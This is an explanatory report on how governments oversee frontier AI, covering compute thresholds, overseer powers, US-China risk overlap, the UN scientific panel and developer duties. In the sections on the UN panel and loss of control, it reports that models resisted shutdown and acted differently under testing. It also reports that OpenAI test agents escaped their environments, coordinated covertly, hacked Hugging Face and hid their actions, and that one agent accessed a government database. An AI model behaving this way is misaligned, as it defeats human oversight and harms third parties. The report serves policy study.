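# Where States Agree and Disagree on Oversight of Frontier AI

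## What is oversight of frontier AI, and who can carry it out?

Oversight of frontier AI means checking how companies train, test and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. The checker may be the company itself, a government with authority over it, or an outside body such as a private testing organisation, and may or may not have the power to make the company change course. Governments took up the subject recently. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced the first multilateral text to single out the most advanced systems. The European Union wrote general-purpose models into law a year later, in its AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the regulatory concept of general-purpose AI to that act.

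### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. It is not a frontier model if it is much less capable than the best models.

Turning the idea of frontier AI into a legal test has proved hard, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that no agreed definition exists. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art on broad tests of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12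 months. These definitions all compare a model with others, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying as others improve.

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which duties apply. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier model law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that this count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the computation before it knows what the finished model can do, and more computation tends to bring more capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025)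 therefore describes them as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

Compute thresholds have known faults. Training computation for leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, while better algorithms let capable models fall below it. The same paper found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticizes thresholds more generally for imposing a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly vary continuously.

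The US federal government uses a third method, designation. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June 2026. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. A model could therefore count as frontier under California law, which considers only computation, but not under the federal order.

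### Where the developers are, and why their rules travel

Few countries host a company that trains such models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea; Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", since the index uses a hand-picked list that also takes account of citations and historical interest. Fewer countries meet a stricter test. Using outside estimates of training computation, Schwab and colleagues found no developer in their twenty jurisdictions above California's threshold by July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both below it.

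Hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese models are nevertheless close behind in capability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, trailed the frontier by about eight months in April 2026.

All other states govern models built abroad, by companies they can neither license nor tax. During training, developers make the choices that determine what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those choices. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, and the images can then appear wherever the model is used. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, making it an open-weight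 model, nobody can recall it. For this reason, governments have begun to examine models from one another's countries. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was due for open-weight release within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills were well below those of the newest frontier models.

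A jurisdiction's rules can also change what companies do elsewhere. The "Brussels Effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU law worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. This happened with data protection, where firms had to rebuild their systems. Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether it will happen with AI. On one view, a developer can cheaply sell the same model everywhere and give the safety documents only to European customers. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much. The effect therefore depends largely on whether a given rule changes the model or only its documentation. California has similar ambitions. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as shaping AI policy "beyond our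 borders", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Another worry is about rules that apply in only one country. Scholefield and colleagues report the argument that competing states will neglect safety if each fears that its own rules will hold back its own companies.

### Three kinds of overseer

A model's developer is always one of its overseers. It has the model before anyone else and knows how it was made, but it also wants to sell it. Most governments still rely heavily on developers. Schwab and colleagues collected 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either).

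A government can oversee by right. It can demand documents, set conditions and go to court, if its legislature has given it the power to do so. Its usual weakness is knowledge, and this is why several governments have set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. (Some have since changed their names; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute.)

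An outside body is a checker that is not part of the developer. It may be private, like METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Evaluators say that this access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to do the work. An outside body may also be international, though no international inspectorate for AI exists. Public testing institutes are harder to classify. Britain's belongs to the government, but it examines models by agreement with the developers, has no statutory mandate and cannot order anything, so it deals with companies much as a private evaluator does. An institute of this kind is independent of the companies but not of the government.

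### The ladder of powers

An overseer's powers matter at least as much as its identity, and they range roughly from mild to severe. The examples below from California's law are based on the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and those from Japan's law are based on *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

| Power | What it means | Example | Source |
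|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | The public can read the developer's safety policy or test results | California makes large developers post a safety framework online | CalMatters |
| Report | An authority learns things the public may not | Developers tell California's emergency office about critical safety incidents | CalMatters |
| Test | The overseer examines the model itself | Britain's institute tests models that companies choose to submit | Schwab and colleagues |
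| Advise | The overseer recommends a change, which the developer may refuse | Japan's government can issue guidance and disclose who ignores it | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Delay | Training or release waits for a check | A proposed treaty would let a network of institutes pause development | Scholefield and colleagues |
| Forbid | A model may not appear, or a use is illegal | The EU bans certain uses, such as scraping facial images | Schwab and colleagues |
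| Punish | The developer pays for a breach | California's attorney general can seek civil penalties | CalMatters |

The example for delay is only a proposal. The US order of June 2026 comes close by inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. But the scheme is voluntary, and a company that declines faces no delay.

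A strong form of forbidding is prior approval, under which nobody may release (or even train) a model until a government agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares it with the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors in the United States, where a company must show that its product is safe before selling or building it. That reverses the ordinary burden of proof. The US order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

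Overseers need not acquire these powers in order, and none holds all of them. A developer can publish its tests of its own model, delay the release or withhold the model altogether, but it can also change its mind. Outside bodies, including public institutes, can usually only test and advise unless a law attaches consequences to their findings. Of the eleven jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that have an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings, the AI Office. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates the market for AI testing, gives its regulator similarly limited powers. The regulator's audits are advisory and cannot block a release, but a critical incident triggers immediate intervention.

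### Binding and voluntary, models and uses

A binding rule creates a legal duty, but a company may decline to follow a voluntary one. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 22% are in binding law.

The line between binding and voluntary rules is not always clear. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, in full force since September 2025, but it contains no fines for companies. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out how a developer can meet binding duties. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI binds only those who want to sell to the state. A useful check is to ask what happens to a company that does nothing. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report incidents can't be enforced in practice unless it has someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report.

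Rules also differ in whether they cover models or uses. Rules on models apply to developers because of what their models are or can do, while rules on uses apply to anyone who uses a model for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a separate class for each. It defines "high-performance" AI partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, and "high-impact" AI by sector and consequence.

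*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers whether to regulate only harmful uses of AI. It grants that existing liability law already gives firms a reason to take care before they deploy a system, and that more paperwork does not tell them what responsible deployment looks like. But it still gives developers a role in preventing major harms, including harms to people who never used the model. An authority can also test for a capability before release, but can usually act against a misuse only after somebody has committed it. For harms that cannot be undone, that seems to me too late, and it is the main reason to have rules on models at all. Legislatures have nonetheless found uses easier to handle. Of the 127 prohibitions in Schwab and colleagues' data, 90 address a use, 24 address a capability, and the rest address outcomes. About half of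 the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

### The international forums

No single organisation governs AI internationally. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected instead a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. The main ones are these:

- The AI summits are meetings of governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris.
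- The G7 runs the Hiroshima Process, which issued principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.
- The G20, which adds China, India, Brazil and other large economies, adopted AI principles in 2019.
- The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has had AI principles since 2019 and supplies definitions that many governments borrow.
- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.
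- The United Nations has nearly every state as a member, and its General Assembly votes on resolutions about AI.
- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the only binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the national testing institutes.

### How to read a state's position

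The evidence of what a state wants is its laws in force, the texts it has signed, its votes, and the speeches of its leaders and diplomats. These often conflict because laws take years, far longer than speeches, and because the legislatures that write them have different priorities from the diplomats who negotiate declarations. Governments also change. The United States had a reporting rule for models above 10^26 FLOP under President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, until the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

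Laws in force deserve the most weight because they oblige somebody to do something and are hard to reverse. Bills should be weighed separately. Outside the EU and South Korea, Schwab and colleagues found mandatory language on risk assessment only in bills, in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria, and none had passed by July 2026. Signatures come next, and their weight depends on what the text covers. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed the Council of Europe treaty, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models. A vote for a non-binding resolution commits a state to less than a treaty signature does, and a speech commits it to the least, though it may be the earliest sign that a policy is about to change.

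A state's refusal to sign a declaration also needs careful interpretation. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, yet the United Kingdom continued to run one of the most active testing institutes. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend judging a state by its whole portfolio of laws, guidance, institutions and budgets instead of its best-known document, and they warn that a written commitment does not prove compliance.

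Japan shows both the use of this ranking and its limits. It held the G7 presidency when the group launched the Hiroshima Process, and it endorsed a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems. Schwab and colleagues found domestic provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, none of them binding. Japan's laws alone therefore require very little of developers, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Canada, also a G7 member, relies on a voluntary code too, but the expert they interviewed there thought it had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

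## Which dangers do governments agree need watching?

The United States and China build most of the world's leading models, so it matters whether they worry about the same dangers. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, reading each in its original language. They collected the documents in April 2024. Most dated from 2023 or later and came from national governments, but the set also included white papers and technical reports from AI companies. The researchers left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own public, which is a harder test of agreement than whether both countries signed the same declarations.

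The team read the documents line by line and tagged 430 relevant passages with the risk or remedy each described, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two team members then separately graded how closely the countries' views matched in each category, and resolved their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the countries mostly understood or stressed the issue differently. The team did not calculate how consistent the coding was, so the grades are informed judgements.

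| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Systems fail in unusual conditions; bias; nobody can explain a model's output; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
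| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed most on fairly ordinary questions of product quality. Both wanted systems to work as required and users to know what they are dealing with. They agreed only moderately on dangerous capabilities, which include helping with weapons and escaping human control.

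The American half of the comparison is badly out of date. Executive-branch documents account for 161 of the 189 US passages, and the study relies heavily on Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110. Siddiqui and colleagues expected some policies to survive the change of president, such as export controls on chips and work on technical standards, but noted that the Trump administration avoids the word "safety".

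### Four extreme risks

An opinion piece from July 2026 reverses this picture. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which Forbes published before the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reposted it, lists four dangers on which the major powers are supposedly converging:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons
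- persuasion and manipulation on a very large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control

Official texts support some of these much better than others.

Governments agree most firmly on the danger of cyberattacks. Biden's order named autonomous cyber capabilities as a danger, and a safety standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned that AI might write malware. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 goes further by using cyber ability as its test for a frontier model. But the US and China fear different attackers. Siddiqui and colleagues point to another US order, which restricts investments that could improve the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern", in practice China.

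The US and Chinese governments use similar words about biological and chemical weapons but assess different things. Biden's order focused on how much help a model adds beyond what an attacker could find on the internet, weighed against the model's value for defence. In China, TC260 mentioned such weapons in a 2024 standard, then dropped the reference from a later draft. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing to answer, even if it was capable of helping someone build a weapon. Newer Chinese documents may have narrowed the gap. GCSP cites a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the organisation Concordia AI that requires tests for extreme risks before release. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries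 would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists.

The case that governments agree is weakest for persuasion. OpenAI's safety framework covered it, but Biden's order did not, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that few in China recognised it as a dangerous capability. Chinese regulators have long watched for algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, but this related fear seems to be more about who might organise the public than about a model manipulating its users.

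Both countries acknowledged that loss of control could cause catastrophic harm when they signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. However, the subject came up far more often in the American domestic documents. California law requires developers to report incidents that involve loss of control. GCSP calls loss of control the most debated of the four dangers.

Some of the article's other evidence is also weak. It credits the United Arab Emirates with a framework that belongs to a company, G42. It also says that Brazil has passed a law, but Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil's mandatory rules on risk assessment were still in a bill in July 2026. The American and Chinese governments do seem to agree that criminals and terrorists should not get dangerous help from AI. The texts do not yet show the same agreement about manipulation, or about what a model might do on its own.

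### Two shared scientific assessments

Governments have also tried to agree on the facts. Those at the Bletchley summit commissioned a review of the science, which first appeared as an interim report. A full edition followed in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. When ministers discussed the new edition that month, Bengio said the rapid rise of AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, was a notable change since 2025, according to Digital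 Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

The second assessment has broader political backing. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, for three-year terms. The vote was 117 to 2. China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two members nevertheless come from the United States, as many as from China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

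The central finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. This is partly because companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and in laboratory settings some have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

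The panel's evidence on GCSP's four dangers is uneven, though it is concrete for cyberattack. When Mozilla used advanced models to search Firefox for flaws, the number of security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, and an attacker could use the same ability. On persuasion, the panel cites research in which further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and in which false claims worked as well as true ones. By GCSP's account, governments dispute the danger from biological and chemical weapons least. The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use such weapons, but it listed the extent of the danger among the things science cannot yet settle.

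The two assessments largely agree. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists labour disruption, biosecurity, personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks among the concerns the assessments share. Policy specialists at a meeting in July 2026 credited the reports with bringing the international forums closer on risk. However, Bengio led both teams, and the UN panel cites the earlier report for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma, so the two assessments did not reach their agreement independently.

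In the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, Ressa described the UN text as a minimum that all 40 members could accept. The panel is more cautious in its disclaimer, where it claims broad consensus but does not expect every member to endorse every point.

### Why the panel made no recommendations

At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had not said whether an international body should examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The General Assembly had divided the work in the same way, so that the panel establishes the facts and states discuss what to do in a separate Global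 Dialogue on AI Governance. This division is hard to maintain in practice. For example, the panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option".

States disagreed about the independence of the UN's AI panel during the negotiations to create it. Developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

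After the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown it was independent of either states or industry. Member states appoint its members from the secretary-general's shortlist, and its secretariat is in a UN office that has its own policy mandate. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and the panel has published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on their evidence. They added that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk resembles the research agendas of its best-known members.

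They say that none of this proves outside influence, and they do not question the members' integrity. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.) The panel can answer that its members have promised to take no instructions from any government, and that the staff who helped with drafting report to the panel on substance. But that promise does not cover financial interests, and publishing them would take little effort. The World Health Organization already discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports.

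### How loss of control reached diplomacy

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence for loss of control came mostly from laboratories. Then AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) dates the attack to July, while Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places it between May and July.

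The UN panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The panel defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said that the three conditions for it that researchers had long warned of had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws the immediate lesson that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the graver one that today's training can produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but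 it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that emphasis. They see a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law is an established remedy, and they think the brief wrongly presents it as a technical mystery. The disagreement affects who should provide oversight, because courts can judge negligence without understanding how a model forms its goals. But the two explanations are compatible. The panel's third condition is already a badly secured environment, and poor security does not explain why the agents attacked another company.

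According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned against science-fiction imagery. He said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest.

In a second case, which involved a government directly, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The UN Security Council met the same day to discuss the safety of frontier AI, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. This count reflects attention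 more than agreement, since some speakers were concerned with access to AI and others with control over it. One small sign of common ground is that Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed the panel's warning almost word for word and without objection in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

### Dangers that only some governments put first

Political stability is among China's top concerns. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content than on capabilities relevant to national security. Providers whose services could mobilise the public must file their algorithms and security assessments with China's internet regulator. Elsewhere, this kind of control can itself count as a danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with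 tighter media control more favourably, and it warns that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture".

European governments give more weight to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The EU's ban on scraping facial images and the Council of Europe's treaty both reflect this. The UN panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations guided them. Privacy was the one risk on which American and Chinese documents overlapped only weakly. Europe also has its own reasons to fear manipulation. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election over digital interference, although the role of online platforms remains disputed. Yet even in Europe, rights compete with other aims. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations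 for high-risk uses by 16 months.

For many other governments, the main danger is being left out. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

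Both rich and poor countries worry about job losses, but the evidence is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Most such studies come from advanced economies, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cautions that policy based on them may not suit the countries where two thirds of the world's workers live.

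Exclusion can also make AI less safe. A patient who had received intravenous antibiotics was told, in a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that the drip contained insecticide. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so a government that relies on another country's English-language tests may miss dangers to its own people.

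## What do states expect AI developers to do themselves?

Governments rank the dangers differently, but those that regulate frontier models expect much the same of developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules as of June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four recurring measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess each model for dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks they find.

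CSIS checked nine texts for the same list of obligations. Six were US state bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, and bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a model law proposed by the AI company Anthropic. CSIS calls the result an emerging global baseline, but its sample includes no Asian law.

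Much of the similarity comes from shared authorship. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that SB 53 draws on. The same few companies lobbied in every capital. CSIS therefore thinks that the texts evolved together, and doubts that Europe exported its model.

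Most of these duties are now law. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and powers to enforce them and punish breaches began a year later, according to the Korean reporters 이 and 남 (2026) in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and South Korea's AI Basic Act on 22 January. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023 and has since added standards and guidance, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

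### Writing a safety framework

Most safety frameworks consist of a developer's promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches certain capabilities. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

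Signatories to the EU's code of practice define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that none of their models has reached. They also estimate when one of their models might reach it, which gives the authorities time to prepare. A company that does not sign must prove its compliance with the AI Act in some other way.

California requires a framework by statute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer sets its own thresholds, but it must follow its framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within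 30 days.

New York copied most of this language. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more precision, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. An earlier draft would also have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed that ban.

South Korea's law requires a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout a model's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Developers send the results to the science ministry. China has no binding rule requiring developers to keep a framework with capability thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that it adopt such a rule. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks, but is only guidance.

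### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest models must evaluate them, using their own staff or outsiders. The Act's code of practice specifies four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It also calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as when training reaches a given amount of computation.

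California and New York define the danger more narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Neither law lists manipulation. But both cover models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must send the authorities a summary of the risks from that use, normally every three months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so rules that take effect only at release would not have covered them.

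South Korea's detailed requirements are in a notice that the ministry drafted in September 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks, and the accompanying guidelines recommend adversarial testing. The ministry planned to finalise the main decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

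China also requires testing before release, through its security assessment for services that could mobilise the public, but the tests mostly cover other risks. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, lists what to test under 31 headings, including illegal content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and unreliable output. It is stricter in one respect than the American laws, because it sets numerical pass marks, while California lets each developer choose its own. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules still chiefly address harmful content and ordinary security, and they urge regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks.

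Some Chinese testing already goes further. In November 2025 CAICT, the state-linked think tank, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so theft could undo a developer's other precautions. CSIS found security measures in every text except Anthropic's proposal, an omission it calls surprising.

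The AI Act makes cybersecurity one of its four duties for the largest models. California and New York require developers to explain in a framework how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and from their own staff, though neither law sets a security standard. Because this requirement covers only unreleased weights, developers can still publish their weights. China's 2025 emergency guidance for generative AI treats tampering with a model and hidden backdoors as security incidents, and its amended Cybersecurity Law now mentions monitoring AI risks.

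### Reporting incidents

Every one of these jurisdictions expects developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines differ widely.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU (code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm, including to fundamental rights | CSIS |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | AGORA |
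| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York State Senate |
| South Korea (2025 draft) | 7 days after a serious incident | Baker Botts |

Chinese regulations also require reports, and the emergency guidance sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

Definitions of an incident differ even more than the deadlines. In California and New York, stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody is killed or injured. If the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack under these laws only on some other ground, such as that the agents had deceived the company to escape its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, or that the damage exceeded $1 billion. Under the EU's code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself. A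 developer could therefore have to report a breach to the EU within five days without having to report it to California at all.

### Telling the public

California law requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model or a substantially changed version of one. Most need only give a basic description of the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must say what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

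To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The developer renews this registration every two years, and officials do not judge whether the model is safe.

Developers disclose less to the public in other places. The documentation required by the AI Act is for regulators and the companies that build products on a model, and South Korean developers report their safety results to the ministry. Even California exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law. Its emergency office must instead publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027.

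### Protecting staff who report dangers

Staff may know about a danger long before any regulator does. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the reporting employee every month. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

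Whistleblower protection is the least widely shared of the six duties, although CSIS considers it cheap and highly effective. The EU relies on its existing whistleblowing directive, which CSIS considers strong. New York's legislators included protection for staff in their first draft but then deleted it, and the Seoul commitments never included it. Baker Botts and Zhang and colleagues describe no equivalent in their accounts of South Korean and Chinese rules.

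### Where the duties are only guidance

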